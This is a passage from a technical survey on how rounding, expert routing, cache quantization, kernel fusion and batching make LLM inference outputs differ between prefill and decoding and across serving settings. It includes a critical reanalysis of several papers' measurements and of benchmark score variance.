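where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and both sums run over the chosen experts. Suppose experts A and B nearly tie for the last place. A rounding difference in the scores can then replace A with B. Since their scores are almost equal, B gets almost the same weight g that A had, and the output changes by about g · (E_B(x) − E_A(x)). The size of this jump depends on how much the two experts differ, not on how small the rounding difference was.

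Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often two engines chose different experts for the same token. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training engine. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, counting one decision per token per layer. 94% of tokens got different experts in at least one layer, and the average was about six layers per token.

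The KL divergence between the two engines was 0.00154, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without separate experts). When Ma and colleagues made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had used, the divergence fell to 0.00075. Routing therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the excess over the dense model. This fraction is rough because the two models also differ in size and training, but the drop itself was measured on one model processing the same text.

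These rates don't isolate the effect of prefill versus decoding, since SGLang and Megatron also use different kernels. Changing the batch within one engine seems to have much less effect, as most such changes left this model's log-probabilities identical in the whole-engine tests described earlier. Identical probabilities don't prove that the router chose the same experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that two routes give the same result if the swapped experts produce the same output for that token. Such an exact match should be rare in a trained model.

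Most expert swaps must be nearly harmless if 94% of tokens take a different route somewhere and the text still mostly makes sense. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) supports this with a comparison of the normal route through the last expert layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 alternatives, on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. Every route gave the next token a high probability where the model's prediction was confident, but where it was uncertain, the best alternative gave the token a much higher probability than the normal route did. Those alternatives may differ more from the normal route than a swap between two nearly tied experts would, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of rounding. It still suggests that routing changes matter most where the logit margin is small.

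Rounding has no obvious bias toward one expert over another, so these swaps are probably noise, though with occasional large jumps. Ma and colleagues found that tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between engines were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one.

Raising the router's precision reduces the mismatch between engines only up to a point. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a model in FP8 with its router in FP8, BF16 or FP32, and compared the results with a BF16 training engine. The FP8 router gave the largest gap, a KL divergence of about 0.004 early in training. A BF16 router reduced the gap, but an FP32 router was hardly better than BF16. One likely reason is that the router's input already differs between the engines, and exact arithmetic from that point on can't undo the difference.

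### Full experts

A token's route can also depend on the other tokens in the batch, even without rounding error. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts in one pass to keep the load even. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a scheme that fills the places in batch order. With 100 tokens, ten experts, one expert per token and no spare capacity, each expert has ten places. If the router picks the same expert for 14 tokens, that expert doesn't process the last four.

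Tokens from the same text can compete for an expert. *OpenMoE* (2024) gives the example of a text with so many line breaks that they fill up the expert that usually processes them, and the layer drops later tokens meant for that expert. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead selects the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) used the resulting dependence between requests to extract other users' prompts.

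The measured rates of unprocessed tokens are high but come from older designs. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), which studied image models, found that layers with 16 to 32 experts commonly left about 15% of tokens unprocessed. With hundreds of experts, the rate could exceed 40% to 50% in some layers. The routing formula for Qwen3 has no limit on tokens per expert, so each token always gets its top K experts. Limits could return because *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes adding them at inference to reduce delays, though they have no effect until an expert is full.

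Once an expert is full, further tokens are systematically not processed by it. If places are assigned in batch order, these are the tokens at the end of the batch, and changing the number format will not restore the missing expert. Prefill and decoding also reach the limit at different times, because all the tokens of a prompt compete for places in the same prefill pass, while each request usually contributes only one token to a decoding pass.

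### Recurrent layers

Recurrent layers replace attention's growing cache with a state of fixed size. In a simple version, the state is a matrix S, which each token updates and then reads:

Sₜ = αₜ · Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the token's key, value and query, oₜ is the output, and αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast old information fades. Mamba-2 uses this kind of update. Gated DeltaNet also erases what the state stored under the same key before writing the new value.

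Decoding makes one such update per token. Doing the same in prefill would leave most of the GPU idle, so prefill divides the text into chunks, processes the tokens of each chunk in parallel, and passes only the final state to the next chunk. With ordinary numbers in place of matrices, two decoding steps compute

α₂(α₁s + x₁) + x₂

and the chunked method computes

(α₂α₁)s + α₂x₁ + x₂

*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma et al., 2026) explains that Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet have an exact chunked form because their updates are linear in the state. The chunked form used in prefill and the step-by-step form used in decoding are algebraically equal, but they multiply different numbers and round at different points. For these layers, prefill and decoding therefore differ only by rounding, and higher precision reduces the difference.

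However, the state carries old errors forward. If each decoding step adds an error of at most δ and the state keeps a fraction α of the old error, the total can reach δ/(1 − α), which is 50δ when α = 0.98. Real errors partly cancel, but a layer whose state decays slowly can still build up far more error than one whose state decays quickly.

In test-time-training layers, the state is a small neural network. Each token trains this network by one step of gradient descent, and each step depends on all the earlier ones. If the network is nonlinear, the exact chunked method no longer works, but computing several steps from the same starting point is a faster approximation.

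Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, the target is 1, and each token moves the state half the remaining distance. Processing two tokens in order brings the state to 0.75. If both steps are calculated from the starting state, each adds 0.5 and the state reaches 1. Calculating in FP32 would not change either result. This example is linear, so it has an exact shortcut, but a nonlinear network has the same problem without the shortcut.

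Loo and colleagues' ParaTTT layer starts from a guess at all the training steps and improves it in repeated parallel passes. In one version of the method, each pass makes at least one more token exact, so a text of 1,000 tokens would need at most 1,000 passes. In practice, prefill uses two passes, while decoding applies the exact update.

On texts of 512 tokens, a few passes came close to the exact result. On longer documents the gap was larger, and extra passes closed only part of it. The trained models seem to have adapted to the approximation, because a model trained with two passes got worse when prefill used more than two. This suggests a systematic difference caused by the number of passes rather than the number format. The evidence so far comes from research models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

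### Rounding in the cache

An 8-bit KV cache holds nearly twice as many tokens as a BF16 cache of the same size, but it introduces a rounding error in every stored key and value. That error usually doesn't change once the engine has stored the number, so every later token that reads the number gets the same error.

In some caches, even a number that is already stored can change. In the decoding cache that Patel and colleagues built, the 32 tokens in a block share one scale for each entry of their value vectors, and the kernel raises the scale if a new value doesn't fit. In their example, the scale is 1/16 and the cache stores token 200's value of 20 as 320. Token 208 then has a value of 50, which would be stored as 800, above the limit of 448. The kernel doubles the scale to 1/8, stores the new value as 400, and rewrites the old one as 160, which still represents 20. Rewriting a very small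 value this way could lose bits.

In the repaired kernel, the rewritten numbers are used only for later tokens, so no information leaks from the future. Prefill and decoding still don't match exactly, because in decoding the newest token uses its own key and value in BF16, while prefill has already rounded them to FP8.

Qiu and colleagues note that engines such as vLLM can compute the cache scales during the first forward pass after startup. Two servers with identical weights could then round later requests differently if their first requests differed. Fixing the scales in advance avoids this, but they may suit some texts poorly.

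In Qiu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-bit cache alone produced a slightly larger gap from the BF16 training engine than 8-bit linear layers alone. They suspect that errors accumulate over long replies, but they didn't test that explanation separately. A BF16 cache would remove the error from storing the cache in 8 bits. If prefill and decoding both read the same 8-bit cached values, they could agree more closely with each other while still differing from the full-precision model.

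### The same formula, rounded in different places

Two engines can store all their activations in BF16 and perform the same operations in the same order, but still round at different points. Suppose a layer adds 0.003 to 1 and multiplies the result by 1.5. If one kernel does both steps, it can keep 1.003 in FP32, compute 1.5045 and round that to 1.5078, the nearest BF16 number. If each step has its own kernel, the first has to store its result in BF16, which rounds 1.003 to 1, and the second then returns 1.5.

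Fusion, which combines several steps in one kernel, is a standard way to avoid slow memory access. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, found that fusion changed where rounding happened in three parts of Qwen models: RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by their position in the text; SwiGLU, an activation function; and the addition and RMSNorm that follow each attention or feed-forward step. They generated replies in vLLM, recomputed the token probabilities in Hugging Face's software, and tried keeping the intermediate numbers in FP32 in each part. The table gives their estimates of the KL divergence between the two programs, multiplied by 10,000.

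| Parts kept in FP32 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| RoPE | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| Addition and RMSNorm | 6.10 | 7.49 | 3.49 |
| All three | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 |

Matching all three parts reduced the gap by 9% to 26%, so most of it came from other sources, such as different matrix-multiplication and attention kernels. Using FP32 for SwiGLU alone widened the gap in two of the three models. Errors from different parts of a network can partly cancel, so removing one may expose another. Raising the precision of one engine can therefore make it agree less with the other, even if it brings that engine closer to the exact answer.

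Ke and colleagues also examined whether these rounding errors average out. If numbers fall evenly across the gaps between neighboring BF16 values, regardless of gap width, rounding up and rounding down balance, so the mean error is zero. The outputs of matrix multiplications and attention were typically close to this pattern, but the numbers affected by fusion were not. The sums before RMSNorm were the most uneven, which may be because adding two BF16 numbers tends to produce results at a few regular positions, such as halfway or a quarter of the way between neighbors. An uneven pattern can still be symmetrical and have a mean error of zero, so these measurements don't show whether moving the rounding creates a consistent bias.

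## Paired runs with and without a cache

Kernel code shows that prefill and decoding can round differently, but not how much their results differ. The simplest way to measure this is to run the same model twice on the same machine. The first run decodes normally, with a KV cache. The second has no cache and reprocesses the whole text for every new token, so each token comes from a fresh prefill.

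Researchers can let each run generate its own text and note where the outputs first differ, or they can give both runs the same fixed text and compare their internal values.

### 31,500 pairs of answers

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, tested LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B in FP16 on a single H100. They used 700 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. They wrote their own generation loop, instead of using the one in Hugging Face's Transformers library, to record the scores of all candidate tokens at every step and give the cached and uncached runs the same random numbers. With three ways of choosing tokens (greedy decoding and two kinds of random sampling) and five random seeds, they generated 31,500 pairs of replies of up to 128 tokens each.

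The cached and uncached replies differed in every pair, even under greedy decoding. The mean KL divergence between the two runs' predictions ranged from 10.7 to 12.8 and stayed high through all 128 steps. The cached run solved more problems in eight of the nine combinations of model and sampling method. With greedy decoding, for example, Mistral solved 6.6% of problems with the cache and 2.0% without it.

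Chodavarapu and Xu attribute all of this to FP16 rounding. To test this, they ran 600 problems per model for 32 tokens in both FP16 and FP32. In FP32 the KL divergence almost vanished and no token changed. But the FP16 runs in this test gave a KL divergence about a hundred times smaller than in the main experiment.

| Model | Main run, FP16, greedy: mean KL | Control, FP16: mean KL | Control, FP16: token flips | Control, FP32: mean KL |
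|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.68 | 0.113 | 1.15% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 11.46 | 0.122 | 1.14% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.66 | 0.112 | 1.03% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

According to the paper's abstract, FP32 reduces the divergence by eight orders of magnitude, a figure that comes from comparing the FP32 control with the main experiment. Compared with the FP16 control, which used the same number of problems and steps as the FP32 control, the reduction is about four- to five-millionfold, or between six and seven orders of magnitude.

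### Why rounding is unlikely to explain the larger figures

A KL divergence of 10 means that tokens that are likely in the cached run get, on geometric average, about 22,000 times less probability in the uncached run. By comparison, Ma and colleagues measured a divergence of only 0.00064 for a dense model when they ran the same text through two different engines, even in the coarser BF16 format.

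Letting the replies run freely explains much of the gap. If one reply begins "Natalia sold" and the other begins "First, we", their tenth tokens are largely unrelated, and a KL divergence of 10 between the two predictions is unsurprising. An early separation is therefore enough to produce the main figure, but this doesn't explain why the replies separated so early. In all three models, the median position of the first differing token was step 0, which Chodavarapu and Xu describe as the first generated token.

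Their own control makes that hard to attribute to rounding. The control's flip rates must be per token, since no whole number of problems out of 600 gives 1.15%. If each token flipped independently at that rate, about three quarters of 128-token replies would contain at least one flip, and the median first flip would come around the 60th token. In other paired runs, replies have typically matched for hundreds of tokens.

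Even 0.11 may overstate the effect of rounding. Dividing each model's control KL by its flip rate gives between 9.8 and 10.9, close to the KL of the main run. Roughly this would happen if the two loops agreed almost perfectly on most steps and were already continuing different texts on the remaining 1%. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the control mostly measured how often replies had diverged.

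Chodavarapu and Xu also report that the prompt produces identical hidden states in every layer under both methods. Identical states give identical scores, so greedy decoding should pick the same first token in both runs. Perhaps their step 0 is the second token. A majority of replies would then still diverge there, which would require near-ties between the top scores in most of them.

The accuracy figures are also odd, with all 18 scores between 1% and 7%. Chodavarapu and Xu attribute the low scores to the 128-token limit, which cuts off some solutions, and to a prompt format that leads models to imitate the worked examples. They treat the scores only as a sign that one path is systematically better. But there is no obvious reason for rounding to favor the cached path, let alone triple Mistral's score. A fault in the uncached loop, however, would lower that loop's score.

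The statistical evidence is also weak because only 700 of the 3,500 pairs in each condition are distinct. The rest are repeats, since changing the random seed has no effect under greedy decoding with deterministic kernels. For LLaMA-2, the accuracy gap comes to about 23 correct answers against 14.

In a smaller experiment published a month earlier, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 tokens generated with and without a cache from each of six models, and every token matched. The models had 135 million to 4 billion parameters and ran in BF16 on an Apple laptop chip. The experiment used only one prompt, "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms", so the result is weak evidence about rare flips. With a flip rate of 1.1% per token, all 180 tokens would match about one time in seven. Six matching replies would be very unlikely if most replies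 separated at the first or second token, but the models, chip and software differed between the two experiments.

Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiment on the same models. The FP32 result is easier to believe because a user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False* traced a similar disagreement to BF16 and got matching scores after loading the model in FP32.

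### Faults that look like rounding

If something other than rounding made the replies differ, the most likely causes are the positions, attention masks or input tokens that the two loops passed to the model. In a hand-written loop, the programmer has to track these separately for the cached and uncached runs, and a mistake often produces fluent text instead of an error message.

In *Significant generation degradation and repetition loops when enabling KV-cache for Qwen3-VL*, another Hugging Face forum thread, a user wrote one greedy loop with a cache and one without. The model described a photograph of a cat normally without the cache, but with it the description decayed into "and a large, and a large". Someone replied that the cached loop never passed the model an updated attention mask or the position of the new token, and that the installed version of Transformers was too old for the model.

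A bug in the library can also make the two runs differ. Some layers of Gemma 4 reuse keys and values from earlier layers, and Transformers passed these along inside the cache object. According to Charly21r, who proposed the code change *Fix Gemma4 use_cache=False producing bad logits* in April 2026, turning the cache off left those layers without the shared keys and values. The layers calculated their own instead, some using keys in place of values, and the model's scores became garbage. *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* addresses another bug, in which recurrent layers restarted from an empty state whenever a cached pass contained more than one token.

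Qasim and colleagues encountered a fault of this kind in Gemma 3, where 29 of 34 layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited stretch of preceding text. When they recomputed keys and values without the cache, their code didn't reproduce the window's positions and mask. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level of random guessing. Accuracy didn't change on the five models without sliding windows.

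They also tested five methods that save memory by deleting cache entries, which removes part of the model's context. Even when these methods kept three quarters of the entries, they gave KL divergences between 7.5 and 14.1. Chodavarapu and Xu's main figures fall within this range.

Bugs also tend to cause much larger differences than rounding does. *Bug Report*, a user's account of a padding problem in Gemma 4 12B, compares the logits for a prompt with and without filler tokens in front. With most amounts of filler, the largest change in any logit was about 0.5, which the user attributes to BF16. With exactly seven filler tokens, the largest change was 40, and the top-ranked token became a special audio token.

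The loops of Chodavarapu and Xu may have contained a fault, but this is only an inference from the size of their figures and the disagreement with their own control. The FP32 result rules out a simple fault, such as a wrong mask or position, because that would make the replies differ in FP32 too. If there was a fault, the main experiment must have differed from the control in some other way, perhaps in its code or in how it prepared the prompts. Running the main experiment's exact loop in FP32 on a few dozen problems would probably show whether there was one.

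### Layers, patches and shared heads

Chodavarapu and Xu also compared hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, at decode step 1. In LLaMA-2, the length of the difference between the cached and uncached vectors rose from 3.45 in layer 0 to 362 in layer 1. In Mistral it rose from 25.8 to 902, while in Gemma it stayed between 1.0 and 1.4. In layer 0, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.49 for LLaMA-2 and 0.015 for Mistral.

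A simpler explanation than rounding for the cosine of 0.49 is that the two runs were no longer processing the same token. The measurement came from problems with especially high divergence, one step after the point where most replies separated. Rounding can't plausibly lower the cosine that far in one layer, because the error would have to be at least 87% as long as the vector itself. Chodavarapu and Xu put the typical error of an FP16 sum at 0.036%, so it would have to grow about 2,400-fold almost immediately.

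To locate the error, they used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes to match. For the 600 problems per model with the highest KL divergence, they copied the cached run's hidden states into the uncached run at step 0, first one layer at a time and then in all layers. Patching a single layer typically changed almost nothing, and patching every layer increased the divergence by 3% to 5%. They concluded that the error must be in the KV cache, though they acknowledge that this is an argument by elimination.

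The process of elimination doesn't work well here, because an uncached run keeps only its tokens from one step to the next. It recalculates every hidden state at each step, so a patch at step 0 can affect later steps only by changing which token the model picks. The patch would leave a lasting difference uncorrected whether that difference came from the cache, a mask or anything else.

The cache and the hidden states aren't independent stores of information either, since each layer computes a token's keys and values from that token's hidden state. Qasim and colleagues replaced the hidden states of a prompt about the language of France with those of a prompt about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as for the second prompt, no matter which layer they made the replacement at. A more direct test would swap the cached keys and values themselves,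 which Chodavarapu and Xu call the most important next experiment.

They also argue that grouped-query attention makes the error worse. In this design, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so a rounding error in a shared key reaches all of them. Four independent errors of equal size typically add up to twice one error, while four identical errors add up to four times one error. Sharing among four heads could therefore at most double this part of the error, and probably increases it by less, since each head applies its own query to the shared key.

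The measurements don't support even that. From layer 0 to layer 1, the difference between hidden states grew most in LLaMA-2, which doesn't share key-value heads. It grew 105-fold there, against 35-fold in Mistral, where four query heads share each key-value head. Mistral's difference was larger in absolute terms, but its hidden states may just be on a larger scale. Gemma, where two query heads share each key-value head, had the smallest differences. In the control, the three models had nearly the same KL divergence and flip rate. They also differ in size, training and head width, so a fair test would need versions of one model that differ only in how many query heads share each key-value head.

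### Comparing activations on the same text

Feeding a saved reply back through the model avoids most of these problems because both passes contain the same tokens. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) did this in *TOPLOC* as part of a method for checking an inference provider's work. They generated replies to 2,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16, one token at a time with a cache, and then ran each full text through the model in a single prefill. They compared the last layer's hidden states from the two passes for the 2,048th decoded token.

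They measured the exponent of each number, which doesn't change while the number stays between the same two powers of two. The rows group the vector's entries by size.

| Entries compared | Same exponent | Off by one | Off by more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 64 | 99.2% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| Largest 1,024 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| All 4,096 | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Two nearly equal numbers can have different exponents, as the neighboring BF16 values 3.984 and 4 do. Large differences in exponent were almost all in the smaller half of the entries. In about 0.2% of all entries, the exponents differed by 100 or more, which Ong and colleagues attribute to larger numbers cancelling to exactly zero. They also found that mantissa errors in the largest entries grew only moderately with the token's position, as later tokens relied on more cached values.

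The large entries of the two vectors were thus still nearly the same after 2,000 decoding steps in a coarser format than FP16. This is hard to reconcile with the other study's finding of vectors at right angles in the first layer after a single step. The two studies used different models, but nothing about Llama 3.1 should make it thousands of times less sensitive to rounding than LLaMA-2.

*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a similar check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with hidden states from an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. The mean difference was between 0.002 and 0.009. Positive and negative errors can cancel in this mean, so it is a better measure of bias than of typical error size. Because the hardware also differed, the figure can't be attributed to prefill and decoding alone.

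### The same tokens in blocks of 16, 32 or 64

Speculative decoding lies between step-by-step decoding and prefill, because the large model checks a short block of drafted tokens in one pass, using the existing cache. *Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (Woo and Kim, 2026) studies it on the Rebellions ATOM+, a neural processor (a chip built for neural networks). The chip's software compiles a separate program for each block size, so it is easy to tell which program produced a result.

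They fed identical token sequences to Qwen3-4B in programs built for 16, 32 and 64 rows. The difference between the final hidden states was about 2% as long as the hidden state itself, which leaves the cosine similarity above 0.999. The largest change in a single entry was 0.81. The top token stayed the same in all of their short test sequences.

The drafted tokens can also form a tree of alternative continuations, with a mask that hides each branch from the others. Arranging the same tokens as a tree instead of a line, with the block size unchanged, shifted the hidden states by about 1%.

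To find where this second difference began, Woo and Kim recorded the intermediate results of the first layer. The normalized inputs, queries, keys and values were identical to the last bit in both arrangements. The first discrepancy, at most 0.00024, appeared in the attention output and grew in the steps after it. They suspect a changed reduction order inside attention but did not examine the kernel. Recording the results slightly altered the compiled program, so the normal version might behave differently.

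Small shifts still changed many answers. On 120 GSM8K problems, going from a 16-row line to a 32-row tree changed the text of 55 answers from Qwen3-4B and 9 from Qwen3-8B. The tree version also used a larger program for the final scoring step, which by itself changed 20 answers from the 4B model and none from the 8B. The number of correct answers barely changed, going from 104 to 103 for the 4B model and from 104 to 105 for the 8B. Three repeats of each setup gave identical tokens, so none of these differences came from run-to-run variation.

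An earlier comparison isolates the effect of block size. Two versions of the decoder used the same 16-row program, but one kept reprocessing some tokens that were already in the cache. Their replies matched on all 60 problems, so reprocessing cached tokens did not change the replies on this chip when the program stayed the same. A version with 64 rows matched the 16-row decoder on only 25 of the 60.

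Woo and Kim traced the one answer that the smaller model got right without the tree and wrong with it. The two versions' replies matched for 269 tokens. At the next token, the top two candidates were 0.0625 logits apart in both versions, but in opposite order. Woo and Kim then ran the same 269 tokens through the 32-row program as an ordinary sequence, without a tree. This produced exactly the tree version's hidden state and the same wrong token, so the change from 16 to 32 rows was enough to cause the error.

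### What a paired run can settle

A paired run can isolate rounding if both passes process the same tokens and the researcher repeats the comparison in FP32. The repeat takes little extra work and catches most faults in masks and positions, because the differences they cause don't shrink at higher precision. When each run generates its own tokens, the useful measurements are the position where the outputs first differ and the gap between the top two logits there.

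Even a sound comparison applies only to the programs it tested. Woo and Kim saw six times as many changed replies in one Qwen3 model as in another, although the larger model also ran across two cards. Running requests one at a time also doesn't reproduce the changing batches of a real server. And since both runs round, a researcher needs a third run in higher precision to tell which is closer to the exact answer.

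The size of a shift in hidden states is also a poor predictor of its effect on a probe, because the probe measures activations along only one direction. A 2% shift along that direction could move a borderline score past the threshold, while a shift of the same size at right angles to it would leave the score unchanged.

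## Sweeps over serving settings: benchmark answers and refusals

Output text depends on the hidden state in a similarly selective way, because a greedy choice depends only on which logit is highest. Suppose the leading token has logit z₁ and the runner-up has z₂, and another serving path changes them by d₁ and d₂. The runner-up overtakes the leader when

d₂ − d₁ > z₁ − z₂

The right-hand side is the logit margin. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that, exact ties aside, the chosen token changes if and only if some other token satisfies this inequality against the leader. If both logits rise by a whole point, the chosen token stays the same. If the leader's logit drops from 20.5 to 20.375 while the runner-up's rises from 20.375 to 20.5, the chosen token changes, although each logit has moved by only one BF16 step.

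### Where tokens flip

As expected, flips occur only at near-ties. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 to generate replies to 150 prompts, with a limit of 128 tokens per reply in every run. Compared with decoding one token per pass, padding the prompts changed 68% of the replies, decoding them in batches of four changed 69%, and checking four drafted tokens per pass changed 60%. Repeating the original method on 60 of the prompts changed none.

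Across the three methods, 296 replies differed from the original. At the first differing token, the original margin between the two leading tokens was at most 0.375, and in 39% of cases they were exactly tied. Over all positions, the median margin was 3.12, and only 1.5% were exact ties.

How small a margin has to be depends on the number format. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and measured how much the margin changed at 32,640 positions.

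| Format | 99.9% of margin changes were at most | Token flips |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.375 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.047 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000055 | 0 |

The BF16 changes are eight times as large as the FP16 changes, as expected because BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits (2³ = 8). In a separate FP16 run, all 62 flips occurred at the 4.3% of positions with a margin below 0.05.

Batch size, which ranged from 2 to 64, hardly affected the size of the changes, but whether any changes occurred depended on the exact combination of text length and batch size. In BF16, with texts of 384 tokens, about 54% of margins changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in a batch of 32. With texts of 512 tokens, none changed in batches of 8, 16 or 32. A researcher who tested only 512-token texts would conclude that this model was batch-invariant, so a reported flip rate is hard to interpret without the text length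 and batch size.

The size of the error inside the network predicts whether replies will diverge much less reliably than the margin does. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and found that the hidden states differed about as much on prompts where the replies agreed as on prompts where they diverged.

### From one token to a different reply

Two replies rarely come back together after a token flip. If each token has a probability p of flipping, independently of the others, the probability that two replies have diverged by token T is

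1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.2%, close to the FP16 rate above, 18% of replies diverge within 100 tokens and 86% within 1,000. Divergence is practically certain by 10,000 tokens, a length reasoning models often reach on hard problems.

The formula is only a rough guide because p isn't constant. Thinking Machines collected 1,000 greedy replies about Richard Feynman, which had no flips in their first 102 tokens (102,000 tokens in total). At the next token, 8 replies diverged from the other 992. Most of the variety came from later near-ties, since the most common of the 80 different final texts appeared only 78 times.

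The share of replies that change also varies with the kind of text. When Khan and R checked four drafted tokens per pass, 41% of replies to GSM8K's math problems changed, compared with 81% of replies to ARC's easy science questions and 74% of replies to its harder ones. Margins of 0.25 or less were about twice as common in the ARC replies as in the GSM8K replies.

Flips also seem to cluster in some replies. On 42 other GSM8K problems, the same method flipped 37 of 5,253 tokens (0.7%) when the researchers held the preceding text fixed. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 59% of 125-token replies would change, compared with the 41% observed. Clustering could explain the gap, because one text may contain several near-ties and another none, and only the first flip in a reply counts toward divergence. The comparison is loose, since the two sets of problems are small and different.

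Reasoning models are at a disadvantage on both parts of the formula. They write longer replies, and Du and colleagues found that they reached very small margins 1.7 times as often as instruction-tuned models of the same size.

### Twelve ways to run the same benchmark

In the best-known sweep, Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding under every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The tests were AIME'24 (30 competition math problems), MATH500 (500 math problems) and three sets of programming tasks.

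The largest effect was on AIME'24, where the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve settings. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which readers could easily mistake for the gap between the best and worst scores. That gap was at least 20 points, or six problems, because twelve scores with this standard deviation must span at least 17.5 points and each problem is worth 3.3 points.

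The paper lists the individual scores for the six A100 settings. Here they are as the number of problems solved out of 30:

| Setting | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 2 GPUs | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| BF16, 4 GPUs | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| FP32, 2 or 4 GPUs | 13 | 13 | 13 |

No BF16 setting appears to be better than the others, and Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the accuracy results as a whole. They did find patterns in how much the top token's probability varied before replies diverged. The variation was typically 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16 and less than 0.1 in FP16, and it was slightly larger on A100s and in smaller batches.

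If a model samples one answer to each of 30 problems, its score has a standard error of at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The observed spread of 9.15 points is almost exactly that maximum, though with only twelve settings it is uncertain by about a fifth. Changing the batch size or GPU count therefore had about as much effect as asking the model again with random sampling. Variation of this size can easily produce a ten-point gap between two reasoning models on a single greedy run of AIME.

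The chat models' scores varied much less on AIME'24, with standard deviations below two points. Their replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models, and they solved so few problems that their scores could vary only slightly.

On MATH500, almost every solution changed in BF16, but accuracy changed little. According to the main text, over 90% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's solutions diverged somewhere across the settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. An appendix gives 99.6% and 5.8% for the twelve settings, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

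### Does averaging solve the problem?

Instead of relying on a single greedy run, researchers can sample several answers to each problem at a nonzero temperature and report the average. Yuan and colleagues tested this on A100s in six settings, with 16 and 64 samples per AIME problem. They argue that BF16 still adds variation beyond the intended randomness of sampling, and they attribute most of the remaining spread between settings to limited precision.

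Sampling 16 answers to each of 30 problems gives 480 answers, so the standard error of the accuracy is at most √(0.25/480), or 2.3 percentage points. It is lower for a model that rarely succeeds. The table compares the standard deviation of accuracy across the six BF16 settings with the largest sampling error possible at each model's average accuracy, all in percentage points.

| Model | Spread, 16 samples | Maximum sampling error | Spread, 64 samples | Maximum sampling error |
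|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 | 2.27 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 | 2.27 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 1.40 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The spread is below the maximum in all eight cases, so sampling error alone could explain it. This isn't proof, because the maximum assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, and the actual error is smaller when the model always solves some problems and never solves others. Calculating the actual error would require each problem's success rate. But when the number of samples quadrupled, the spread shrank by a little more than half on average, about as much as expected from independent noise.

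Yuan and colleagues are still right that precision caused the scores to differ. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP32 scored exactly 11.46% in all six settings with 16 samples, which would be very unlikely at a nonzero temperature unless each setting used the same random numbers. In BF16, the same random numbers led to different answers. When a random draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens, a small change in their probabilities is enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer is then a new sample.

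This also makes the zero spread in FP32 easy to misread. It comes from drawing the same sample six times, and that sample's score can be as far from the model's average as any other's. FP32 makes a score easier to reproduce, but not a better estimate of the model's ability.

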